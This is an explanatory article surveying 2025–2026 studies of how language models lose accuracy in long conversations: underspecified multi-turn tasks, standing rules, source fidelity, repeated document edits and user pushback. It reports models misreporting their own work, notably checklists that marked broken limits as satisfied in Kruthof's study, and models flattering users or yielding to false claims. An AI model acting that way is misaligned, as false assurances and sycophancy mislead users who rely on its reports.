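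Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much the words of each answer overlapped with those of the correct answer. The average fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7 percent, when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points, or 16.3 percent, when it searched with only the latest one. With the first method, unreliability rose by 47 percent while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, a pattern similar to that in the original experiment. Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B, which ranked fifth on complete questions, lost only 0.7.

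It is less clear, though, that the conversation caused the loss. Handa and Azad also tested giving all the pieces in one message. Averaged over the seven retrieval methods, the rewording alone lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over several turns raised them by about 0.6. The extra turns allow more searches, which can find passages that the first one missed, and more attempts at the answer. Without retrieval, the rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and the turns lowered them by a further 1.5. Pairs of runs in which the software found every necessary passage both times are better evidence of a problem with the conversation. The sharded runs in these pairs still scored 11.6 points lower, although the rewording may account for some of that too.

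### Two messages are enough

Splitting a task into just two messages can make a model much less reliable, which suggests that the number of turns is not the main problem. Laban and colleagues tested this with 31 tasks, each divided into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole task in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight, so more than half of the rise had come by the second message. Its aptitude was 100, 87 and 90 respectively. The experiment covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the tasks were unusually complex, so performance might decline more gradually on simpler ones.

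A small extra experiment on translation supports the same conclusion. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything so far into English. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini got worse. These conversations matched many of the others in number of turns, but each message was complete in itself, and no later sentence required the model to undo its earlier work.

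The 39 percent drop therefore mainly measures the effect of underspecification, where the model has to reply before it knows the whole task. It comes from comparing two ways of giving the same instructions, so it can't show whether a model is worse at turn 50 than at turn 5. Plotting accuracy by turn would mean little here anyway, because nobody could reliably solve Josh's problem before learning what he paid for the house.

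Missing information explains only part of the drop in scores. In another variant, the user ended the conversation by repeating all the requirements in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, compared with 59.1 in ordinary sharded conversations and 90.9 when the opening message contained all the pieces. The final message gave it the same information in one place, so the remaining gap probably comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers.

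Extra turns can also lower accuracy when they change none of the requirements. Chen and colleagues added two messages in which the user asked for clarification of something already settled, and average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell from 88 to 58, while Luna's fell from 93 to 92.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent after it was trained to wait for the full task and then answer as it would have answered a single message. This suggests that even a small model often has the necessary ability and mainly needs to learn to use it in conversation. Telling a model what to expect helps much less. When Laban and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could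 ask questions, its average score rose by about one point.

### Simulated users

An obvious objection is that the simulated user is unrealistic. People don't usually give their requirements one at a time, and someone who had asked for Taylor Swift and Maroon 5 would probably complain about getting 35 minutes of Taylor Swift. The simulated user rarely made such corrections, so in this respect the test may be harder than real life.

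Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are artificial and call the experiment a stress test, but they think it underestimates the problem. Their simulated user always states the goal at the start, supplies something useful in every message, never gives up in frustration and has revealed everything by the end. Real users don't always do these things. The researchers also checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98 percent of them valid, so outright mistakes by the simulator can't explain the drop. But the check didn't measure how closely the conversations resemble real ones, and without real users it is hard to know whether the test overstates or understates the problem.

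Laban also told The Decoder that users who change their minds would probably cause steeper drops. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. In their experiment, the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then either accepted or rejected it. Accuracy was 5.6 points lower than in an ordinary sharded conversation when the user accepted the change, and 8.1 points lower when the user rejected it, even though a rejected change should not affect the answer. About half of the 8.1-point drop also appeared when the user only asked for clarification, so the extra messages account for some of it.

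Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the user less predictable by having the request change during the conversation. They worked backward from an existing task, so that the user might first ask for a restaurant in New York and later change it to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The conversation always ended with the original task, so they could still use the original answer to score the model. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on school mathematics, from 80 to 71 on database queries, from 65 to 57 on web research and from 86 to 80 on repairing software. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on software repair.

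Three other models scored zero on software repair, but these scores are a poor measure of their reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files. The users in this experiment still followed a script, with stock phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", and would not have noticed if the model had gone wrong.

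## Rules stated early and needed later

In a sharded conversation, a model has to reply before it has received the whole task. With a standing rule, the user states the rule in full, but the model must keep following it as the conversation moves on to other things. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, a user tells GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. Eight turns later, the model recommends a pair of Sony headphones for their noise cancellation, in a fluent sentence that also gives their price, $349.

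Four tests published between December 2025 and October 2026 measured how well models keep to what users told them earlier. In one, accuracy fell by more than half within ten turns. In another, it hardly changed over twelve turns, and in a third, the models still had every fact right after more than 140.

### Fifty turns of everyday rules

*SEQUOR* uses rules that real users gave to chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns, putting every sentence in quotation marks or writing as if to a child. The researchers used a model to extract the rules from an archive of a million chats. They kept 1,446 that suit most tasks, that models don't follow by default and that model judges usually agree on.

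The test simulates 200 users who each ask 50 questions about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer, and every version of the test has the same questions, so only the rules differ. In the Single version, the user states one rule in the first message. In Tuples, the user states three at once. In Add, the user starts with one rule and adds another every five or ten turns, up to three. In Replace, a new rule cancels the old one every five or ten turns, and Everything mixes additions and replacements at random. A reply passes only if it obeys every rule in force.

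The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost between turn 1 and turn 50. Replace and Add are the versions with a change every ten turns.

| Model | Single | Tuples | Replace | Add | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
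| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

In Everything, most models end below 60 percent, and only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stay above 70 percent throughout. Add is even harder. Gemini is the only commercial model in the test, and it is a lightweight one from March 2026. The averages therefore mostly describe open models that are now well behind the best.

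The 65-point loss in Add exaggerates the decline, because it compares replies that had to obey one rule with replies that had to obey three. Grading errors by the judge, GPT-oss-120B, add to the exaggeration. It recognized 98.8 percent of sample answers written to break a rule but only 88.3 percent of those written to obey one. If its errors are independent, it would pass a reply that obeys three rules only 69 percent of the time, so even a model that never broke a rule would lose about 20 points in Add. These errors can't explain the losses in Single and Tuples, where the number of rules stays the same. Accuracy is also lower in Add than in Tuples when both have three rules, which is a fairer comparison.

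The Replace results help explain the decline. When a new rule replaces the old one at turn 41, average accuracy returns to about where it was at turn 1, even though the transcript is 40 turns longer. The later questions are therefore not much harder, and a long transcript doesn't by itself stop a model from following a rule. How long ago the user stated the rule and how many replies the model has written since seem to matter more. Transcript length probably has some effect too, since accuracy often falls faster after a replacement than it did after the first turn.

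Some models may have lost the rule because the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded the model's context window. But Gemini's window holds over a million tokens and its conversations averaged 34,000 or fewer, so dropped messages can't explain its losses.

### Bob and the Tuesday shift

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* tests models on DRIFT-Bench, its set of logic puzzles. Each turn adds conditions, and the model returns its solution as structured data with little or no prose. The test therefore measures constraint tracking and logical consistency but can't show whether fluency changes.

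Software reads each exchange and records the new conditions in a ledger, using formal notation. A solver can then distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose a manager has said that Bob must not work on Tuesday. If the ledger also has an entry that puts Bob on Tuesday, no schedule can satisfy both entries, and the paper calls this contradiction. If the entries are compatible but the model's schedule puts Bob on Tuesday anyway, the paper calls it drift. With L for the ledger after a given turn and A for the model's answer:

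- Contradiction: the entries in L cannot all hold.
- Drift: the entries in L can all hold, but not together with A.

A program that checked only the ledger would miss drift, because nothing in the ledger is wrong.

The paper's best method, MUS-Repair, shows the model the ledger and gives it up to two more attempts when a check fails. For a contradiction, it also lists a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of entries that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. For drift, it reports only that the answer conflicts with the ledger. After these retries, drift made up 98.1 to 100 percent of the remaining errors in the four open models tested. The accuracy of the largest, gpt-oss-120b, still fell from 93 percent at turn one to 40 percent at turn ten.

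The design of the test almost guarantees the 98 to 100 percent figure. The program that writes the puzzles adds a condition only if the puzzle remains solvable, so the ledger can contain a contradiction only if the software records a condition wrongly. This was rare even before the retries, except with Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-8B, the checks found a conflict between answer and ledger 12,089 times and a contradictory ledger once. The figure therefore doesn't show that repair removed the contradictions and left drift behind, since there were hardly any contradictions to remove.

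A solution counts as drift even when the condition it breaks came from the latest message. Qwen3-8B solved only 72 percent of the puzzles at turn one, when there was nothing earlier to forget. With MUS-Repair, the model also had the ledger in its prompt. Many of the errors that the paper describes as forgetting are therefore probably failures to solve a puzzle whose conditions the model could still read.

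### Stating a rule and obeying it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* uses StateTrack-Bench to test directly whether a model that breaks a rule can still state it. Each dialogue has one standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user then makes requests meant to make the model break it, such as asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, the researchers can split the dialogue into two copies. The model answers the next request in one copy and lists its current instructions in the other. Because the copies are separate, asking about the rule can't remind the model to follow it.

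For each pair of copies, let r be 1 if the model states the rule correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let b be 1 if its reply to the request obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Over N pairs, the paper defines a score called State Integrity Collapse, or SIC:

SIC = (1/N) × Σ |r − b|

SIC is the sum of two parts. SIC⁺ is the share of pairs in which the model states the rule but breaks it (r = 1, b = 0), and SIC⁻ is the share in which it obeys the rule but doesn't state it (r = 0, b = 1). Comparing each pair separately keeps these mismatches from cancelling out. If a model states but breaks the rule in two pairs out of ten, and obeys but doesn't state it in one other, SIC is 0.3, while the averages of r and b differ by only 0.1.

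Seven models produced 875 replies, of which 79 failed. The model could state the rule in 70 of these failures, which is 88.6 percent of failures and 8 percent of all replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the other six models could state the rule in a similar share of theirs, 27 of 32.

A smaller check in the same paper gives reason to doubt the 88.6 percent figure. The main test is supposed to fail a reply that obeys the rule but answers the request badly, so some of the 79 failed replies may not have broken a rule. The smaller check scored 70 replies separately on the request and the rule. Thirty failed overall, but 17 of those obeyed the rule. The other 13 broke it, and the model could state the rule in only three of those cases. In ten other cases, the model obeyed a rule that it didn't state.

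Refusals may explain some of this reversal. In at least one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule but refused to state it. Gemini stated the rule in none of its ten cases, though it had done so for 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. A model's apparent memory of a rule therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers ask.

GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the seven models tested. The paper says the judge never evaluates its own replies, which doesn't fit its description of the main test. As a check for bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0 and 91.5 percent of them. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and GPT-5.4 favored its own family by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. If the 200 replies were split evenly among the seven models, only about 29 came from GPT-5.4, too few to reveal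 a small bias. A large bias seems unlikely, since GPT-5.4 ranked fifth and its grades matched the majority verdict of three people on 93.3 percent of another 120 replies.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models can state a rule and still break it. Models developed research proposals under five to eight fixed limits, such as a maximum budget, while the user kept asking for something more novel or more rigorous. Before the final turn, Kruthof used a separate request to have each model restate the limits. All 1,423 complete restatements reached the required 80 percent accuracy. Yet the share of final proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 judged to have stretched or broken a limit ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

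Opus judged that 91.1 percent of the faulty proposals stretched a limit rather than clearly breaking it. The fault rate depends on the judge, and GPT-5.4, which graded more harshly, put the range at 42.1 to 98.7 percent. But human raters who didn't know which model or condition they were rating also found more violations under pressure, with outright violations in 36.6 percent of those proposals, compared with 7.7 percent of those written in one turn.

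Kruthof's instructions also asked for a checklist of the limits at the end. He examined 282 cases in which five commercial models had stretched or broken a limit. The checklist covered that limit in 229 cases, marking it as satisfied in 223 and as a problem in none. Such a reply is worse for the user than a fluent one that doesn't mention the fault, because it gives a false assurance about the very thing the user would want to check.

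It is still unclear why a model breaks a rule that it can state. Trouble with counting explains a few cases. In StateTrack-Bench, six models could state every numerical rule at turn 50 but obeyed only 79.2 percent of them, and all five failures involved counting something in the reply. A model can know that it must write exactly 60 words and still lose count. Kruthof's limits rarely require counting words, and his results suggest that the user's requests lead the model to break them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of faulty proposals rose from 42.1 percent at turn 1 to 78.9 percent at turn 2, as soon as the user began to push, and then only to 86.8 percent by turn 5. There was no such jump when the user just said "Continue."

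### Two hundred noisy turns

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, the models barely declined, despite the irrelevant text in every turn. GPT-4o still had all twelve opening facts and rules right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had all twelve right at turn 200. When the user tried to change the project's codename from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the conflict and asked for clarification.

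A model judge also gave the replies a combined score for coherence and correctness. GPT-4o received 10 out of 10 throughout, and DeepSeek mostly received 8 or 9. Neither the writing nor the facts got noticeably worse, which is evidence against both forms of the claim about long conversations, at least for this task.

The task was easier because the model summarized the conversation at most turns. GPT-4o often repeated the facts word for word, so it could copy them from its previous reply instead of finding them 100 turns back. The test also mainly checked whether facts appeared in the summary, which is closer to stating a rule than to obeying one.

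GPT-4o kept twelve facts straight for 142 turns, but another experiment in the same paper shows that it could not be relied on to follow an instruction it had just received. When asked in a single message for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, it gave five, and when asked for 1,000 words on climate change, it wrote 326.

### How much the number of rules explains

The tests differ greatly in how many rules apply at once.

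| Test | Rules in force | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEQUOR*, Single | 1 | 50 | Models lose 26 points on average |
| *SEQUOR*, Tuples | 3 | 50 | Models lose 38 points on average |
| DRIFT-Bench | About 2, rising to about 17 | 10 | gpt-oss-120b falls from 93 to 40 percent |
| StateTrack-Bench | 1 | 12 | Average falls from 90.9 to 90.0 percent |
| 200-turn test | 12 facts or rules | 142 and 200 | Models keep all 12 |

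The tiny decline in StateTrack-Bench comes entirely from Gemini, which fell from 64 to 54 percent between turns 3 and 12, while the average of the other six models rose from 95.3 to 96.0 percent. Even Gemini's figure is doubtful, because the test has about 25 replies per model at each of these turns, and 54 percent of 25 is 13.5, which is not a whole number of replies.

A rough calculation suggests that the growing number of conditions could produce most of the fall in accuracy in DRIFT-Bench. The puzzles gain about 1.7 conditions per turn, so turn ten has about ten times as many as turn one. Suppose that every condition carries the same independent chance of error, however old it is. Then gpt-oss-120b, which solved 93 percent of puzzles at turn one, should solve 0.93¹⁰, or 48 percent, at turn ten. It actually solved 40 percent. Qwen3-8B, which solved 72 percent at turn one, should solve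 0.72¹⁰, or about 4 percent, and it actually solved 6 percent. A fixed chance of error per condition therefore gives nearly the same result as the steep decline that the paper takes as a sign of something more than a fixed chance. On the same assumption, accuracy with a single rule would stay level, as it nearly does in StateTrack-Bench.

The close match may be partly luck, since the conditions in a puzzle are not independent. Moving one guest at a round table can upset the seating on both sides. Scheduling puzzles end with the most conditions, 12.8 on average, and gpt-oss-120b got 87.2 percent of those answers right. Seating puzzles end with the fewest, 11.2, and it got only 36.3 percent right. How the conditions interact matters as well as how many there are. DRIFT-Bench also has no version that gives all the conditions at once, so it can't show whether spreading them over several turns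 makes any difference.

StateTrack-Bench includes a small trial with two rules at once, in which 26 of 34 replies obeyed both. Gemini failed all five of its dialogues and the other models passed 26 of 29, so the trial is weak evidence on whether a second rule makes the task harder.

*SEQUOR* gives clearer evidence that more rules make the task harder, but models also decline with a single rule, so the number of rules can't be the only cause. Conversation length probably explains much of the remaining difference from StateTrack-Bench, which normally stops at turn 12. In 40 StateTrack-Bench dialogues extended to turn 50, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100 to 95 percent. Those losses are in the same range as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 10.5-point loss in SEQUOR. A moderate loss over 50 turns seems a fair estimate for a capable model with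 one simple rule, but a user with a dozen interacting rules should expect a much larger one.

### Reminders, retries and training

Since a newly stated rule restores accuracy in SEQUOR, an obvious remedy is to keep restating the old one. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tested this as part of a method called Structured State Anchoring. Software repeats the current rule to the model at every turn, converts it into a form a program can check, and allows up to two retries if the reply fails. At turn 12, the full method raised compliance from 54.0 to 78.4 percent for Gemini, from 88.0 to 96.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 96.0 to 99.2 for GPT-5.4. The reminder alone recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance on average and used about 13 percent more tokens.

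A reminder can do harm if the user has since changed the rule. In 35 dialogues where the user revised or cancelled a rule, the models followed the old rule 26 times with an outdated reminder, once with no reminder, and never with an updated one. If a user raises a spending limit from 900 to 1,000, no reminder would be better than one with the old limit.

Asking the model to restate the rules gives mixed results. Kruthof had models review the original limits after turns 2 and 4. The share of faulty proposals fell from 55.4 to 36.0 percent for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4 to 92.1 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0 percent. Llama could already state the limits, so it is not surprising that restating them did little.

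MUS-Repair, the method in DRIFT-Bench, improved accuracy over the best alternative by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.0 for gpt-oss-20b, with the other two models in between. Showing the ledger without the checks helped gpt-oss-20b by about 2 points but hurt Qwen3-8B by about 3, perhaps because the list took up space in the prompt. When retrying answers that conflicted with the ledger, Qwen3-8B corrected only 4 percent and gpt-oss-20b corrected a third. Retries might work better if the software told the model which condition it had broken, an idea the paper proposes but doesn't test. The 200-turn study likewise recommends self-checks and periodic summaries without measuring their effect on long conversations.

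*SEQUOR* tests no remedy, but Yang (2026) used it to test a form of training in *When Instructions Change*. Using 30-turn practice dialogues, Yang trained three Qwen3 models to list the user's rules at the start of their reasoning before each reply, marking which still applied and which the user had replaced or withdrawn. The training rewarded replies that obeyed the current rules and penalized those that still followed old ones.

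On SEQUOR's three-rule version, the untrained models lost 15.9 to 32.5 points over 30 turns, and the trained ones lost 2.5 to 3.0. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, and it suggests that much of the decline comes from habits that training can change. But the three rules never change, so the improvement can't come from tracking which rules have lapsed. It more likely comes from copying the rules out just before replying, from practice with long dialogues, or from both.

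## Keeping to sources and to earlier correct answers

Users rely on a model to report accurately what a document or an earlier message contains, and to keep to correct answers it has already given. Readers can rarely spot either kind of failure from the reply alone, because a reply is just as easy to read when it contains an error, such as a wrong price.

### Patients' follow-up questions

*ThReadMed-QA* uses questions that real patients posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer medical questions. This makes it more realistic than tests with simulated users. It includes only threads in which the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and got an answer to each. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 threads, with their own earlier answers in the context. GPT-4o compared each answer with the doctor's and gave it full marks, half marks or none.

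GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second. All 238 conversations include these three questions, so the fall can't come from a change in which patients the average covers. The evidence on later questions is weaker, because only 109 conversations have a third follow-up, 61 have a fourth and 40 have a fifth, with only 24 questions after that. GPT-5 averaged 61.4 on the third to fifth follow-ups combined, so the decline seems to level off. But patients who ask five follow-ups may have quite different problems from those who ask two, so it is hard to say what would have happened if every conversation had continued.

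The follow-up questions may also be harder than the opening ones. To test whether the models' own earlier answers caused the decline, the researchers replaced those answers with the doctors' answers and asked the follow-ups again.

| Model | Opening question | Second follow-up, after the model's own answers | Second follow-up, after the doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
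| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Three of the five models did worse when the doctors' answers replaced their own in the history. The paper concludes that harder questions cause most of the decline. The result is good evidence that the models' own mistakes are not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out the conversation itself as a cause, because the replacement history is still a conversation. A better check would be to rewrite each follow-up as a complete question and ask it on its own. The doctors' answers also averaged 62 words to GPT-5's 386, so the swap removed a lot of text that GPT-5 could have built on.

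The scoring probably makes follow-ups harder too. A patient may write little more than "That makes sense", and the doctor may reply with a list of warning signs. A model that doesn't give the same warnings without being asked loses marks, even if it has reported everything in the conversation correctly.

GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6 percent of the time right after another wrong answer, but only 6.3 percent of the time after a fully correct one. One error seems to lead to the next, but a thread about a difficult illness would produce the same pattern even if no error carried over. In 16.8 percent of conversations, GPT-5 gave at least one fully correct answer and one completely wrong one.

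These scores measure agreement with a doctor whose answer the model has not seen, so they are only indirect evidence about source fidelity. *HalluHard* (2026) tests it more directly, with 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. A model judge follows the citations in each reply and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30 percent of cases with web search and about 60 percent without it, and GPT-5.2 hallucinated in around 30 percent with search. The questions are hard by design, so ordinary users should see fewer errors. *HalluHard* lists turn position among the factors that significantly affect the rate, but a high average over whole conversations shows that a model is unreliable, not that it gets worse as the conversation goes on. Users can't count on a cited claim being accurate, even when the model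 has just searched the web.

### Finding the same evidence again

In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use earlier evidence as a conversation grows. They put six pieces of evidence, such as charts and screenshots, into a conversation with an AI assistant, then added unrelated messages. They saved the conversation at about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens, and again at about 100,000, after the software had replaced older messages with a summary.

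At each of the four points, the models answered the same 200 questions, starting from a fresh copy of the conversation each time. Only half the questions had an answer in the evidence. The model had to state whether it could answer, name its source and give a short answer. For five of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of answerable questions for which each model gave both the right answer and the right source.

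| Model | 23K tokens | 50K | 80K | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as stable. That is fair for GPT-5, which lost 3 points and then regained 2, but generous for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model that lost about 10 points in all. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of naming a wrong source or none rose from 5.1 to 27.0 percent. Both models still held up better than the open models, some of which almost stopped finding the evidence at 80,000 tokens.

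Liu and colleagues named their study after a failure they call a mirage, in which the model states that it can answer an answerable question but gets the answer or the source wrong. At 80,000 tokens this happened on 78 percent of such questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 39 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 percent for GPT-5. Some of these answers were correct. When asked for the username in a fitness profile, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right one at both 23,000 and 80,000 tokens but named no source at 80,000, a change that scoring only the answers would have missed.

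GPT-5 gave an answer, or claimed to have one, for between 19 and 25 percent of the unanswerable questions. Length did not cause this weakness, since the rate was about as high in the shortest conversation as in the longest.

Compaction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 18 to 44 percent, perhaps because the summary brought some of the evidence back into view. Liu and colleagues also tried requiring the open models to look up the stored evidence before answering, but only the three Qwen models could use the lookup tool. At 80,000 tokens, the requirement raised their scores by 14 to 21 points, but after compaction it lowered them by 8 to 26 points. In one case, the same lookup that had found a chart before compaction returned nothing afterward. At 80,000 tokens, the requirement also increased Qwen3-VL-30B's rate of answering the unanswerable questions by 76 points, so a user would have gained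 some correct sources but also received many invented answers.

The study used only six pieces of evidence, so the exact percentages may not hold for other material. The replies were also short and structured, with almost no prose to judge, so the study can't show whether fluency changed.

### Copying a string exactly

Some sources must be copied exactly. A signed web link, for example, gives access to a stored file only if every character is intact and the link has not expired. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 models 33 tasks in which an agent receives such a string from one online service and must pass it to another. Software checks the string for changes and tracks time with a simulated clock. It does not use the agent's own account of what it did, so a fluent but false report of success earns no credit.

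Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77.8 percent of runs. GPT-5 scored 70.7 percent, GPT-5.1 fell to 48.5 and GPT-5.2 recovered to 74.8. According to Wang and colleagues, the three GPT models share a base model and differ only in later training. They also report that most of GPT-5.1's extra failures involved altered or missing content rather than missed deadlines. A newer version of a model can therefore be worse at copying.

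The scores depend on more than copying, since most tasks also have deadlines or other timing rules. The test also reproduces ways the surrounding software can damage a string, such as cutting it short. It measures how reliable agents are, but it doesn't show whether they get worse over time, because it doesn't compare short conversations with long ones.

Telling the model what went wrong did not help much. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs, it succeeded in 8 with a hint naming the actual failure, 6 with no hint and 5 with a misleading hint. They take this as evidence that the hints are useful, but the difference is only two or three runs.

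### Documents edited twenty times

In the examples so far, the source stays fixed and the model has to report it correctly. When a user asks a model to edit a document, the model's output becomes the source for the next edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated edits.

The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and program code. They paired each editing task with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers ran ten of these pairs in a row, for 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each pair. They wrote a separate comparison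 program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had preserved 80.9 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5 percent (GPT-5.4). Their average loss was about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent across all 19 models. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost intact.

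Most of the damage came from large, isolated failures. For the top three models, between 81 and 86 percent of the loss came from pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. About 38 percent of Gemini's runs and 55 percent of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. A user could therefore check several edits, find nothing wrong and stop checking just before a serious error.

Each edit took place in a new session with no chat history, so only the document carried over. Errors accumulate in the document even if the model is equally reliable at every step, so these figures don't show that the models got worse as they went along. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair of edits and only 0.6 in the last, partly because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits available and the researchers reused them. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved about 87 percent of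 a document when it repeated one pair ten times, but 67 percent when the edits varied.

Document size also matters. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents with about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 percent of those with about 10,000. Starting a new chat for each edit is therefore not enough to protect a long document.

Laban and colleagues did not measure whether the damaged documents still read well, a question that hardly makes sense for a ledger or a crystallography file. Their results do suggest, indirectly, that the damage is easy to miss. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss in the two weakest models but only 22 to 27 percent in the Claude models, where most of the loss was content that was present but wrong. Such errors are harder to notice than a shrunken document, because a recipe with the wrong amount of butter still looks complete.

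The other sign is that GPT-5.4, when asked to rate how well the edited document preserved the meaning of the original, tended to rate badly damaged documents too highly. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the scores from the comparison programs. Polished prose could have masked the errors, or GPT-5.4 may have overlooked them for other reasons. The researchers did not test this by comparing polished and clumsy versions of the same faulty document.

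In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers caution against reading too much into the results. They describe the experiment as a stress test with little human checking, and point out that commercial products can add checks and specialized tools. Their own simple tools, which let a model run code and edit files, did not help. GPT-5.4 preserved 68.3 percent of the documents with them and 71.5 percent without. Models have improved quickly, though. The version of GPT-4o in the experiment, which dates from November 2024, 16 months before GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7 percent.

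### When the user argues back

A model can also abandon a correct answer because the user disputes it. Suppose it correctly adds the figures for the desk and bookcase to get 750, and the user replies that the total is surely 700. If the model apologizes and agrees, it contradicts what the conversation has already established. A model that never revised its answers would be no better, because the user is sometimes right.

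*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measures how often models switch to a user's rebuttal, separating cases in which the first answer was right from those in which it was wrong. Every model switched less often when its first answer was right, whatever the type of rebuttal. Models were also more likely to accept rebuttals with better reasoning, so they were not just agreeing with everything. But rebuttals in a casual, self-assured tone persuaded them most often overall.

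A model can lose accuracy when a user disputes its answers, even if it abandons a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user disputes every answer. If it abandons 20 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, it loses 16 correct answers and gains at most 10, so its accuracy falls from 80 percent to 74 percent or less.

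A false statement can persuade even without an argument. *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (Evans, 2026) describes a test of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini that resembles the party game two truths and a lie. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a follow-up nudge from the researchers increased agreement with a false claim by 28 percent. Some replies praised the user for asking.

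Ashique KhudaBukhsh, who led the work at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), was most troubled by how convincing the chatbots' fabrications were. When they made up a reference to Hitler, they often put accurate historical details in fictional scenes with film characters. Such details could well make a false answer more believable, but his concern rests on his impression of the replies, not on a measurement of how readers reacted.

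In September 2026, researchers at the University of Arizona published a study in *Scientific Reports* of longer disputes with language models. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers repeated false statements, argued more and more forcefully, and gave the models a second chance to correct their errors.

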